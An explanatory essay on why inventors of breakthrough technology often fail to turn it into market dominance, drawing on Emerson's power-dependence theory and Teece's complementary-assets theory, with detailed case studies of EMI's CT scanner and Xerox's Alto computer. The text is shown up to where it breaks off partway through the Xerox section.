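# Why holders of breakthrough technology often fail to turn it into dominance

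## The steps from an exclusive invention to power

Exclusive technology is a working invention or capability that one holder, such as a company, an army or a family, has and others cannot yet use. Such a holder looks well placed to grow rich, control a market or make others accept its terms, and some have done all three. Many others gained little lasting power. Eastman Kodak, the American company that dominated film photography for over a century, built a portable digital camera in 1975 but filed for bankruptcy in January 2012 (Dobbin, 2012, *Former trailblazer Kodak files for Chapter 11*).

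Historians and economists have argued over individual cases like Kodak's for decades, often by asking which executive made the mistake. It helps to ask first what has to go right. An exclusive invention turns into power only if it passes five steps:

1. The invention works, and works well enough that people would give up what they use now. Kodak's 1975 prototype needed about 23 seconds to record one picture onto audio tape, according to Marsh, in *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*, and the first portrait lost the sitter's face in static.
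2. Others cannot copy it. The time before they can do the same thing is the holder's lead.
3. The owner can produce it and use it at scale. A company needs factories, sales staff, repair engineers and distribution for this, which economists call complementary assets (the economist David Teece built a theory of who profits from innovation around them). An army needs trained crews, fuel and a doctrine, meaning shared rules for how its weapons and units fight together.
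4. Other people come to depend on it. They want it, and they have no decent substitute.
5. The owner can set terms. A court, a regulator or an earlier contract can take this freedom away even when customers have nowhere else to go.

A holder needs all five, so it can be good at each and still usually fall short. If an invention had, hypothetically, an independent 80% chance of passing each step, it would pass all five only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real chances are not independent, since a company with a large sales force is also better placed to make customers depend on it, so a strong company's odds are probably better than this calculation suggests.

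The steps also need not come in this order, and a holder can complete one and later lose what it gained. A company whose customers have built their work around its product may keep its power for years after rivals learn to copy the invention.

### Profit, dominance and leverage

Profit is income minus costs. Dominance is lasting control over a market or rivals. Leverage is the ability to make others accept terms they would otherwise refuse. The three often occur together, so people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

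Profit, leverage and dominance don't always occur together. A café on a street with ten cafés can earn a good profit without dominance or leverage, because its customers would go next door if it doubled its prices. A clerk who is the only person able to run a firm's payroll has leverage in the week before payday, despite having an ordinary salary and no market to dominate. That leverage lasts until a colleague learns the system. The only grocer on a small island may make every sale there and barely cover the rent.

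Competition law has a fairly precise test for dominance. The US Federal Trade Commission describes a monopolist as a firm with the long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. American courts typically do not find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the sales of a product in a given area, and some have required much more. They also consider whether the position can last, so a firm with a very high share may fail the test if new entrants could soon constrain its prices. A company with the only working version of a new product starts with 100% of sales, but it is not yet dominant if three competitors are a year away from shipping their own.

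Once a firm is dominant, it can gain leverage from that position. In the FTC's example, a court found that Microsoft had a monopoly over operating systems for IBM-compatible personal computers. Microsoft included its own browser with every copy of Windows it sold to computer makers and made rival browsers technically difficult to use. Computer makers had little choice because they needed Windows.

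The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the most useful account of leverage, though he called it power. In Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, power is a property of a relation between two parties, and to say that someone "has power" means nothing until one adds over whom. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that this equals B's dependence on A:

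P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up by switching. A can depend on B in the same way, so P(B over A) = D(A on B), and A's advantage is B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to experiment. Even without it, these relationships show that an inventor may own something remarkable and have no leverage over a customer who can do without it, or over one who is also the inventor's only source of income.

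Emerson also argued that unequal power relations tend not to last, because the stronger side is tempted to use its advantage, which pushes the weaker side to reduce it. He described four ways the balance can return. If one manufacturer has the only working model of a medical machine, the hospitals that want it can decide they want it less and make do with older methods. They can help a second manufacturer enter the market. The manufacturer can come to want something more from the hospitals, such as the prestige of supplying famous ones. Or the hospitals can buy as a group, leaving the manufacturer no other customers.

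If Emerson is right, a holder that pushes hard for favourable terms shortens its own lead. This is a plausible reading of several industrial cases, but his theory grew out of research on small groups, and he only hoped that it would extend to larger organisations. It also gives little basis for predicting how quickly the balance of power returns, and even five years of leverage can greatly help or harm the people involved.

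Kodak's experience in the years before its bankruptcy shows that a company can earn income from its inventions without becoming dominant. When it announced its bankruptcy filing, Kodak (2012) reported earning over $3 billion since 2003 from licensing its digital imaging patents. Phone and camera makers paid to use Kodak's inventions, so Kodak had some leverage over them. But it did not control the market for either product, and the fees did not keep it solvent.

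### Secrecy, patents and skill

A holder can keep others from using an invention by hiding it, by patenting it, or by being so skilled with it that others can't quickly catch up. Most holders combine these methods, and each weakens in a different way.

Secrecy can protect an invention indefinitely, but it offers the weakest legal protection. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets that the law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, that only a limited group knows, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to guard. This protection applies only against people who obtain the secret dishonestly. A competitor may buy the product, take it apart and use what it learns, or may arrive at the same idea through its own research and perhaps even patent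 it. Manufacturing processes are therefore easier to keep secret than products, which any customer can open up.

The Chamberlens, a medical family in seventeenth-century England, kept the midwifery forceps to themselves when the usual alternative in a blocked birth was to pull the child out with hooks. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell the secret. According to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*, he tried to prove himself on a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day, but failed and fatally ruptured the woman's uterus. He left France without a sale. Phillips credits him with a large practice and a great fortune later. According to Dittrick's *Secrets! The curious history of the Chamberlen forceps*, a Hugh Chamberlen eventually sold the secret because he needed the money, but by then the design had leaked. By the early 1730s practitioners in England,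 France and the Dutch Republic were using forceps, and nearly all of them hid where they had got the instrument.

The forceps were a real advance, and the Chamberlen family did profit from them. But a secret is hard to sell because, as WIPO points out, buyers need to see it before they can judge what it is worth. It is also hard to use widely. The Chamberlens could attend only so many births themselves, and any assistant they trained could have given the method away. Any holder of a secret invention faces the same conflict between keeping others out and using the invention at scale.

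A patent resolves part of that conflict, because the owner can sell the invention openly and still have legal protection. According to the *Patents* page of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, but not the right to make it. The People's Law Library, a legal information website, gives the example of a patentable device that contains a part under someone else's patent. The device's inventor can stop others from copying it but still needs permission to build it. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the filing date, and a US patent has no force outside US territory. In return, the inventor must publish a description clear enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce the invention. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents adds that owners must find and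 sue infringers themselves, that courts can revoke a patent after a challenge, and that publication encourages competitors to "invent around" the patent by reaching the same result with a different method.

A patent can fail to protect its owner well before it expires. It can also come too early to be of much use. Kodak's engineers received the patent on their digital camera in 1978, and by Marsh's account it expired in 1995, a year after Apple introduced the first digital camera to sell for under $1,000. Almost nobody wanted to buy a digital camera in the years the patent covered. One patent also doesn't usually cover a whole product. A laptop can involve hundreds of inventions, by WIPO's estimate, and companies with patents on different parts often license them to each other. Holding some of those patents can help a company bargain for better terms, but it seldom lets the company shut out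 its rivals.

Skill is the least visible of the three and can outlast both secrets and patents. A competent engineer may learn from a published patent how to build one working machine but not how to build ten thousand cheaply, and companies often keep that second kind of knowledge to themselves. According to WIPO's guide to trade secrets, the law can protect know-how that exists only in someone's memory, including knowledge of what did not work, which would spare a rival the same failed experiments.

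An advantage in skill usually ends when skilled people leave. Former employees generally still owe confidentiality for some time, but courts in many places are reluctant to enforce contracts that stop people from working in their own trade. Rivals also learn by practice, and toolmakers build machines that do what workers once did by hand. Armies depend on skill more than companies do, because patents do not stop foreign armies and a weapon cannot be kept hidden once it has been used in battle. Enemies are slower to reproduce the training and doctrine behind the weapon.

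### The cases

The table gives the holder of each invention, the date the invention first worked or went on sale or into service, and the step at which the holder mainly lost the advantage.

| Holder | Invention | Date | Who gained most | Step that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMI, a British electronics and music company | CT scanner, which builds images of the inside of the body from X-rays | 1971 | General Electric | Producing, selling and servicing it at scale |
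| Xerox | Alto, a personal computer with a graphical screen and a mouse | 1973 | Apple and Microsoft | Producing it at scale: Xerox's organisation served the copier business |
| Kodak | Portable digital camera | 1975 | Japanese camera makers, then phone makers | Producing it at scale: the camera threatened sales of film |
| Kodak | Patents on digital imaging | Fees of over $3 billion, 2003–2012 | Makers of phones and cameras | Setting terms: rivals paid and went on selling |
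| Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T | Transistor | 1947 | Specialist chip makers such as Texas Instruments and Intel | Keeping others out: AT&T licensed it widely |
| Sony | Betamax home video recorder | 1975 | JVC, Matsushita and other makers of VHS recorders | Making others depend on it: buyers had VHS |
| Apple | Macintosh computer | 1984 | Microsoft | Making others depend on it: buyers had Windows |
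| British Army | Tank | 1916 | Germany, in 1939–1941 | Using it at scale: doctrine |
| Royal Navy | Aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck | 1918 | United States and Japan | Using it at scale: aircraft and doctrine |

Some entries in the table are easier to defend than others. General Electric fairly clearly gained from the CT scanner, but the gains from the transistor spread so widely that naming any one company understates what computer users and the rest of the electronics industry received. Several holders failed at more than one step, and the table lists only the step that seems to have mattered most.

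The holders did not all lose the same thing. AT&T remained a very profitable telephone monopoly after it gave up control of the transistor, so its case is evidence about dominance over a new industry but almost none about profit. Profit is irrelevant to the British Army's case. Sony lost with Betamax but won in digital cameras, and Apple won with Xerox's ideas but lost to Windows. These mixed records are some evidence against the idea that the outcomes depended mainly on whether a company was good or bad.

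All nine cases are on the list because the holder lost out. They can show how an advantage is lost, but estimating how often this happens would require counting many inventions, including the successes. The failures also cannot prove on their own that a given weakness was the cause. Many companies with poor sales networks or timid managers may have kept their inventions and markets, and this list would leave them out.

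## Rivals with better factories, sales and service: EMI's CT scanner

In 1973 EMI was the only company selling CT scanners. By 1980 it was leaving the business, and General Electric (GE) was the largest seller. GE, an American company, had made X-ray machines since the 1890s and took its first scanner orders three years after EMI reached the US.

David Teece used EMI as his leading example in a 1986 paper on who profits from an invention. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, he explains that the profit can go to the inventor, to imitators, and to companies that own something the inventor needs. He gives many other examples of inventors who lost out. Royal Crown was the first company to sell canned cola and diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business after Texas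 Instruments and Hewlett-Packard began making their own.

### Teece's theory

Teece starts with the appropriability regime, the legal and technical conditions that determine how easily others can copy an invention. He calls a regime tight when copying is hard and loose when it is easy. The regime depends on both patent law and the kind of knowledge involved. Knowledge that fits in a manual is easy to pass on, but tacit knowledge, such as the knack of running a delicate process, usually has to be demonstrated. Coca-Cola's syrup formula has a tight regime, while the simplex algorithm, a method for solving planning problems, has a loose one because anyone can use it after reading about it. Teece thinks tight regimes are the exception, because rivals can design around many patents at modest cost.

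Teece's theory also depends on timing. A new kind of product usually appears in several competing forms. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. Manufacturers use general-purpose equipment at first because they can't tell which form will sell. Once buyers settle on a dominant design, such as the Ford Model T or the Douglas DC-3 airliner, companies compete mainly on price, and large specialised factories start to pay off. If imitators can copy and modify the inventor's basic idea before then, buyers may settle on an imitator's version. The British company de Havilland had its Comet jet airliner in service several years before Boeing's 707, but it had committed to a flawed design and couldn't switch when airlines came to prefer Boeing's. Teece warns that this pattern fits mass markets better than small ones, where several designs can coexist. CT scanners, which hospitals bought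 by the hundred, are a borderline case.

The best-known part of the theory concerns complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair engineers. Teece sorts them by who depends on whom:

- **Generic** assets need no tailoring to the invention. A factory that makes running shoes can make a new running shoe with little more than new moulds for the soles.
- **Specialised** assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping relied heavily on trucks, but a truck owner could cheaply go back to ordinary flatbed loads.
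- **Cospecialised** assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops with special equipment, and that equipment had little use without the engine.

An inventor can hire generic assets from many suppliers, so no single supplier can demand much. But if only two companies have the sales force or repair network an invention needs, they can ask for a large share of the profit, or copy the invention and keep all the profit. Emerson's account of power as dependence leads to the same conclusion.

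### When to license, partner or build

Teece therefore advises an inventor with a tight regime and generic assets to license, because nobody can take the invention or control the assets it needs. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and licensed them to oil companies. Licences work well for petrochemical processes partly because licensees can't work out how to make the catalysts even by analysing them, so a licensee that breaks the contract risks losing its supply.

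When an invention is well protected from imitation but depends on specialised assets, contracts are riskier. Someone has to pay for equipment that becomes worthless if the partners fall out, so the inventor may do better to build or buy the assets itself. It has time to do so because imitators can't enter the market.

The choice between partnering and building is hardest when a technology is easy to copy and needs specialised assets. A partner may learn the technology and become a competitor, but building everything alone takes time and money the inventor may not have. Teece suggests ranking the assets by importance and owning the critical ones, or at least a minority stake in them if cash is short. He sees no point in building something that imitators can build faster and cheaper. An inventor can sometimes make a partnership safer by taking on more of the risk. When Apple wanted Canon to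 adapt its copier parts for the LaserWriter printer, it first committed to paying for a certain number of the parts.

| | Generic assets | Specialised assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to copy | License or hire suppliers | Build or buy, without much hurry |
| Easy to copy | Hire suppliers | Build or buy the critical ones quickly, or partner and accept a smaller share |

Teece accepts that an inventor in the bottom right corner can follow the right strategy and still lose. That is realistic, but it makes his theory harder to test, because a failure there can be put down to either a mistake or bad luck.

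### What a lead is worth

A simple model shows how much these factors matter. Suppose an inventor has a market to itself for T years and then keeps a share s of it for ever. The market yields the same total profit every year, and the inventor discounts future profit at a rate r. The fraction of the market's total value that it captures is:

(1 − e^(−rT)) + s·e^(−rT)

The first term is the value of the years when the inventor has no rivals. The second is the value of all later years, e^(−rT), multiplied by the share the inventor keeps.

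A hypothetical company invents a machine for testing soil, in a market that yields £10 million in profit a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the whole market is worth £100 million today. Two years without rivals are worth about £18 million to the company, and a 10% share of all later profit adds about £8 million, so it captures about 26% of the total.

| Years alone (T) | Share afterwards (s) | Captured at r = 10% | Captured at r = 20% |
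| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 51% | 73% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% | 66% |

In Teece's terms, the length of the company's lead (T) depends mostly on the appropriability regime, and its later share (s) depends mostly on complementary assets. At a 10% discount rate, the company gains more by raising its later share from 10% to 50% than by tripling its lead. At a 20% rate, which gives early profits more weight, it gains more from the longer lead.

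The model leaves out competition and market growth, which usually hurt inventors. Competition tends to push prices down, so the later market may yield less profit to share. Markets for new products also tend to grow, which makes the early years less important. If profit grows at a steady rate g below r, the same formula holds with r − g in place of r. With 5% growth, the soil company's 26% falls to 19%.

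### EMI invents the scanner

An ordinary X-ray shows all the organs and bones in the beam's path on top of one another. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer uses the readings to build an image of one thin slice. Tilly and Handel (1998) report in *The Diagnostic Imaging Equipment Industry* that a scanner can distinguish about 2,000 levels of density, compared with 20 for standard X-rays.

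Godfrey Hounsfield, an EMI engineer, developed the CT scanner from research on pattern recognition. EMI was best known for records, but it also had long experience in electronics, including television and radar. Hounsfield's first research machine, in 1967, took nine days to collect the data for one image and two and a half hours to compute it. These figures come from *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991), a business case based on public sources and interviews with people at EMI and its competitors.

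Most of the radiologists approached during the development of EMI's CT scanner saw no market for it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *40 years of CT*. EMI itself predicted worldwide sales of about 25 machines, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM*, a news report on an essay in a medical journal. That forecast gave EMI little reason to build a large factory or a national repair service, which probably explains some of what it did next.

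The Science Museum Group's *EMI CT Brain Scanner* dates the first trials on patients to 1971. AuntMinnieEurope's *50 years of CT scanning approaches* reports that EMI then made five production machines, all running by the summer of 1973. Three went to hospitals in London, Manchester and Glasgow, and two went to the Mayo Clinic and Massachusetts General Hospital in the US.

The US quickly became the main market. A head scanner cost about $300,000 and the later whole-body scanners about $500,000, but American hospitals had little reason to economise. Insurers and government programmes paid most hospital bills at close to cost, and hospitals could often recover the price of equipment through their charges. Tilly and Handel add that radiologists, rather than administrators, chose the machines, and that up-to-date equipment helped hospitals attract good doctors. By the end of 1977 American hospitals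 and clinics had about 1,000 scanners, compared with about 200 in Western Europe, where public health systems controlled spending more tightly.

### Orders and rivals

EMI couldn't keep up with this demand. Its backlog soon exceeded a year, partly because suppliers were late with a few critical components, and it didn't have an American assembly plant running until late 1976. *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, puts the backlog at 250 orders in 1976. Hospitals that didn't want to wait could increasingly buy from other manufacturers.

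The table uses Mitchell's figures for total US scanner sales and each company's market share. Technicare was an American maker of nuclear imaging equipment. OTA lists its scanners under the name Ohio-Nuclear.

| Year | US scanner sales | EMI | Technicare | GE | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 | $7 million | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1974 | $20 million | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 1975 | $80 million | 71% | 11% | 1% | 17% |
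| 1976 | $160 million | 37% | 46% | 3% | 14% |
| 1977 | $360 million | 41% | 20% | 17% | 22% |

EMI had the US market almost to itself in 1973 and 1974, but American buyers spent only $27 million on scanners in those two years, compared with $600 million in the next three. EMI still did well for a while. If its share of spending matched its share of machines, it took about $290 million of the five-year total, or 46%. Its medical electronics division made a profit of $29.1 million in the 1977 financial year.

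The rivals competed mainly on speed, because a patient who moves during a scan blurs the image. EMI's first commercial scanner moved a single X-ray beam around the head in small steps and took about five minutes per image. Neuroscan, a Californian start-up, copied that approach in 1974. A small Maryland company introduced a whole-body version designed at Georgetown University, and the drug company Pfizer took it over in 1975. EMI's engineers quickly designed their own body scanner and held off both challengers.

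Technicare was a more dangerous rival. It went from an idea to a commercial prototype in less than a year. Its scanner used more than one beam and finished a scan in under two minutes, and in 1976 Technicare sold more scanners in the US than EMI did. EMI responded with a similar machine and a larger American sales and service staff, and regained the lead in 1977. Technicare's manufacturing problems also helped EMI, as did its having few contacts in the X-ray departments that by then bought most scanners.

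GE started its own CT research in 1974 and gained experience by briefly making Neuroscan's scanner under licence. Its new machine used a fan-shaped beam and a rotating X-ray source, which cut the scan time to about five seconds. EMI's machines still moved in a stop-and-go pattern that took 18 seconds, according to *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, a history published by the Japanese imaging trade association JIRA.

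EMI's engineers disagreed about how to respond. The British laboratory wanted to refine the existing design and sell it for much less than GE's, which made sense to people used to hospitals on tight budgets. The American laboratory thought US hospitals would pay for speed. EMI let both carry on. In 1977 the American laboratory also started work on a design with a rotating source and fixed detectors, which American Science & Engineering had introduced the year before. In 1978 EMI bought a fan-beam design from Searle, a drug company that was leaving the scanner market, and hired its engineers. EMI was spending about $10 million a year on medical research and development, and now had to divide that among three designs.

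### Service and training

A hospital that bought a scanner needed help for years afterwards. Its staff had to learn how to run the machine, and a breakdown left half a million dollars of equipment idle. Independent repair firms didn't yet know enough about such new machines. The manufacturer also needed feedback from users to correct its design, and Mitchell explains that this usually came through the sales and service staff. Service contracts also often earned more profit than scanner sales.

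At the end of 1974, EMI had five people selling and servicing scanners in the US. They cost the company about $250,000 a year, less than the price of one scanner. GE had the country's largest direct sales and service network for X-ray equipment. Tilly and Handel put GE's worldwide imaging sales in 1974 at $90 million, or 22.5% of the market, compared with $15 million, or 3.8%, for EMI.

In continental Europe and Japan, EMI relied on established X-ray companies to handle its scanners. Its Japanese distributor, Toshiba, also had a licence to manufacture them, and by early 1978 it was developing its own scanner from EMI's design. Teece describes this danger in contracting with a company that owns the sales network and can learn the technology.

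The advantage of the old X-ray companies grew as the market matured. Several early manufacturers had quit by late 1977, and some hospitals were left with expensive scanners that worked badly and nobody could fix. Buyers began to favour companies they expected to last. Many radiology departments had also been buying from the American X-ray companies GE or Picker for years, so they already knew the salespeople and repair engineers.

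### The slump and the patent suits

By then the US government was trying to slow the spread of expensive equipment. Under "certificate of need" rules, hospitals needed approval for purchases above about $150,000. Teece dates these rules to the Carter administration in 1977, but OTA traces them to a 1974 law that local agencies had been applying since 1976. Some manufacturers responded by selling scanners in modules priced at $149,000. Some states stopped all purchases for a time, according to *Computed Tomography Scanners* (1978), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

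Installations fell from about 40 a month in 1977 to about 20 a month in 1978. EMI had expanded to clear its backlog and then had far fewer orders to fill. Its medical electronics division lost $28.7 million in the 1978 financial year and $27.8 million in 1979, together almost twice its 1977 profit.

EMI's patents didn't keep its rivals out. Most rivals ignored the patents, hoping that a court would reject them or that EMI would settle. EMI's position was also imperfect, because an American academic had filed for a CT patent in the early 1960s and EMI had to settle with him. EMI sued Technicare, Pfizer and GE in 1977 and 1978. Johnson & Johnson, which bought Technicare in 1978, paid EMI $15 million to end the suit against it. That was about a tenth of Technicare's revenue from US scanner sales through 1977, if sales in dollars followed Mitchell's market shares. Teece notes that courts later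 upheld some of EMI's claims and that it continued to receive royalties. The patents therefore brought in some money, but only after rivals had taken much of the market.

Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979. In December Thorn Electrical Industries, another British company, took over EMI, and the following April Thorn tried to sell the scanner business to GE. The US Department of Justice advised GE that the deal would probably break antitrust law, so GE bought only the operations outside the US. The agreement also settled EMI's patent suit. Teece and other writers say only that GE bought EMI's scanner business. The most detailed account is OTA's, written within a year of the sale.

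### Was it really complementary assets?

Teece blames EMI's failure mainly on its lack of complementary assets. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment and needed a lot of training and service. EMI couldn't provide these itself, couldn't easily hire others to do so, and was slow to realise how much they mattered. Other explanations put more weight on regulation or on EMI's managers.

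Many manufacturers blamed regulation for the slowdown in sales. Their best evidence was that in January 1978 GAO thought as many as 2,500 scanners might be running in the US by 1980, while OTA counted only 1,471 in May 1980. But OTA also cites a 1975 forecast by the investment bank Kidder, Peabody of 1,425 scanners by the end of 1980, and the industry probably reached that number a year early. Manufacturers had probably become too optimistic during the boom. By 1980, 85% of general hospitals with 500 beds or more had a scanner, so sales to them would have slowed anyway. The rules also didn't apply to outpatient clinics, and many radiologists opened clinics to get around them.

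Regulation is even less convincing as an explanation of why EMI lost its lead. The rules applied to all manufacturers, and Technicare had already outsold EMI in 1976, when installations were still rising quickly. In 1979 GE sold about $100 million worth of scanners worldwide and EMI about $15 million. I expect the slump hurt EMI more than GE, which had a large X-ray business to fall back on, so regulation probably increased EMI's losses and sped up its exit.

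Critics of EMI's managers argue partly that they were distracted. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* points out that EMI was buying the Blackpool Tower and the Golden Egg restaurant chain while American competitors poured into the scanner market, and that its medical business had no full-time head for some time. Mitchell adds that the music division was doing badly, and that EMI was spending on nuclear imaging, ultrasound and radiation therapy while its scanner laboratories competed for money. Such details are easy to find after a failure, and GE was much more diversified than EMI. The split over scanner designs is stronger evidence against the managers, because it delayed EMI just as GE was pulling ahead.

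Bad management and missing assets are hard to separate as causes of EMI's failure, and Teece treats the company's slowness to see the need for service as part of his explanation. EMI's recovery in 1977 suggests it could have built more of what it lacked. It enlarged its American sales and service staff, opened a factory, introduced a better scanner and won back the lead within a year. An earlier start might have kept it in the business, though not necessarily ahead of GE.

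Other manufacturers' results provide a partial test of Teece's theory and give it mixed support. Technicare overtook EMI in 1976 without an X-ray sales network, because it had a faster scanner. Picker, Philips and Siemens all had such networks, but each had only about 1% of the US scanner market in 1977, when their machines were new or not yet ready. A good network could not make up for the lack of a competitive scanner, but the X-ray companies rose quickly once they had competitive machines. By 1979 Siemens was second in the world with estimated sales of $50 million, and Picker had about $30 million, twice as much as EMI. Pfizer had money but little experience in medical equipment, and its share faded after one good year. Searle and Varian had fan-beam scanners at about the same time as GE, but both had little success and soon left the market.

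The comparison with Searle and Varian is probably the best evidence for Teece, because it shows that GE's type of scanner wasn't enough by itself to succeed. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Varian's machine had technical problems and its name was unknown. GE was also the first company to combine a fast scanner with a large X-ray network, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributed.

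In CT scanning, service and reputation were already deciding sales in 1977, when buyers still couldn't tell which type of scanner would win. This fits poorly with Teece's argument that complementary assets matter most after a dominant design has emerged, when production grows and price becomes important. When hospitals rely on a complicated machine every day, they seem to need support from the first sale.

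Teece thinks EMI should have formed a partnership with a company like Siemens. This might have helped for a few years, but Siemens sold Technicare's scanners in Europe and then brought out its own, and Toshiba was preparing to do much the same in Japan. By Teece's reasoning, a partner with the sales network and the technical skill would have had little reason to stay. EMI may have done better to sell GE a licence in 1974 or 1975, when GE was looking for a design and went to Neuroscan for one. EMI would have given up any hope of dominance in return for a steadier profit.

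### How the theory has changed

Teece contrasts EMI with IBM, whose 1981 personal computer used ordinary technology and standard parts. IBM had a trusted name and published enough technical information for other companies to make products that worked with its computer. By mid-1983 at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it. IBM had gathered its complementary assets without owning them or even signing contracts for most of them. Other manufacturers soon used the same openness to sell compatible computers, and IBM lost its dominance, though Teece believes it still earned an attractive return.

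The IBM case was an early sign of gaps in the theory. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, acknowledges that the 1986 version considered one product at a time and assumed it was already commercially viable, so the theory couldn't explain why so many inventions never reach the market. His 2006 revision added products that combine many inventions, network effects (a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it), and the business models that came with the internet.

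In the 2018 paper, Teece discusses enabling technologies, which keep improving and make other inventions possible in many industries. He argues that their inventors can typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value, and that most of it goes to the companies that build on them. For example, he cites an estimate that shipping containers raised the value of trade among 22 rich countries by 1,240% between 1967 and 1982. The laser had no obvious use when it first appeared around 1960, but it now reads prices at supermarket checkouts. The inventor of such a technology would need complementary assets in dozens of industries, including some that don't exist yet. Teece concludes that private companies will invest too little in enabling technologies without government support, and that the law should do more to help their inventors collect payment.

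Sidney Winter's *The Logic of Appropriability* (2006) places the theory in a line of economic thought that runs from Joseph Schumpeter through Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had pointed out that a buyer who has seen a secret has no need to pay for it, which was the problem the Chamberlens met when they tried to sell their forceps.

Michael Jacobides, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier, in *Benefiting from Innovation* (2006), argue that instead of owning the complementary assets, an inventor can try to shape who does what in its industry, so that many companies compete to supply those assets and none can demand a large share of the profit. An inventor can also profit by buying assets that its invention will make more valuable, an idea Teece had raised more briefly. EMI could have tried to shape its industry by training independent repair firms until hospitals no longer needed a company like GE to maintain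 their scanners. It would have had to do this within two or three years, while the design of the machine was still changing.

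## A company organised around another product: Xerox and the personal computer

When EMI invented the CT scanner, it lacked the salespeople, repair engineers and factories that the product needed. Xerox, the American photocopier company, had plenty of all three in 1973, when its researchers built a personal computer with a graphical screen and a mouse. But Xerox earned little from personal computers, while Apple, Microsoft and several companies that former Xerox researchers founded built large businesses on similar ideas. Xerox had designed its sales force, service network and prices for copiers, and they suited few of its other inventions.

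### A copier that customers paid for by the page

Xerox began as Haloid, a company with about $30 million in yearly revenue and a new way of copying onto plain paper. Its first office copier, the 914, made better copies than rival machines, but it cost about $2,000 to manufacture when a typical office copier sold for $300. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) explains why the 914 looked unsellable. Copier makers charged little more than cost for the machine and made their money on special paper and other supplies. The 914's supplies cost about as much per copy as everyone else's, so Haloid couldn't recover the cost of the machine that way.

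Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market Xerox's copier. Arthur D. Little, the consulting firm that studied the machine for IBM, saw "no future in the office-copying-equipment market" for it. The average office copier made only 15 to 20 copies a day, and few businesses would spend thousands of dollars for slightly better copies.

Haloid launched the 914 by itself in September 1959, and leased it instead of selling it. A customer paid $95 a month, which included the first 2,000 copies, and 4 cents for each copy after that. Haloid did the repairs, and the customer could cancel on 15 days' notice. For a customer who made n copies a month, with n above 2,000, the monthly bill in dollars was:

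95 + 0.04 × (n − 2,000)

A customer making 20 copies a day would have paid only the $95 a month, and Haloid would have needed 21 months to recover the manufacturing cost of a machine that the customer might return in two weeks. Users actually averaged 2,000 copies a day. Over 21 working days, that came to 42,000 copies and a bill of $1,695, so Haloid recovered the manufacturing cost in about five weeks, not counting repairs and supplies.

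Xerox's revenue grew by about 41% a year for a dozen years and reached $2.5 billion in 1972. The historian David Brock, in IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We're Still Living in the Xerox Alto's World*, puts its share of the US photocopying market that year at 90% or more.

The leases also led Xerox's managers to favour fast machines that rarely broke down, because every extra copy brought in money. They saw little reason to develop slow, cheap ones. David Kearns, a later chief executive, described a slow copier as "money plucked out of our pocket". After a 1975 antitrust settlement forced Xerox to license its patents, Japanese companies entered the market with the small copiers it had neglected.

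### The Palo Alto laboratory

In 1969 Peter McColough, Xerox's chief executive, announced that the company would develop "the architecture of information". His speechwriter later said that neither of them had a specific definition of the phrase in mind, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). Xerox also agreed in 1969 to pay about $900 million for Scientific Data Systems (SDS), a computer manufacturer. In 1970 Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, across the country from its executives in New York and Connecticut.

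PARC hired many of the country's best young computer scientists and let them choose their own projects. At the time, most computers filled a room and served many people at once. PARC's researchers wanted to give each person a computer, link the computers together and print whatever appeared on the screen.

Xerox's computer, the Alto, fitted under a desk. Its screen showed overlapping windows and menus, and the user pointed at things with a mouse. Doug Engelbart had invented the mouse at another Californian laboratory in the 1960s. Larry Tesler, a PARC researcher, first set out to prove it was a bad idea. He spent an hour training people who had never used a computer to edit text with cursor keys, then gave them a mouse. After a couple of minutes, they never went back to the keys.

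Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs built Ethernet, the network that connected the Altos. A computer waited until the cable was clear, then sent its message with the recipient's address at the front. If two messages collided, each sender waited a random time and tried again. Gary Starkweather had begun developing the laser printer at another Xerox laboratory. It could print the Alto's mix of type styles and pictures on ordinary paper.

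### From the Alto to the Star

In September 1972 Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker asked their colleague Alan Kay whether he had any money. Kay had about $250,000 set aside for other equipment, and he let them use it to build a computer. Work began in November, and the first Alto was running by April 1973.

The Alto needed a lot of memory because it had to store every dot on the screen separately. Memory chips were expensive, but Brock explains that the researchers expected the price to fall exponentially over the next decade or so. They were trying to build computers that would be affordable in 10 to 15 years, and accepted that each Alto would cost far more than an ordinary office could justify.

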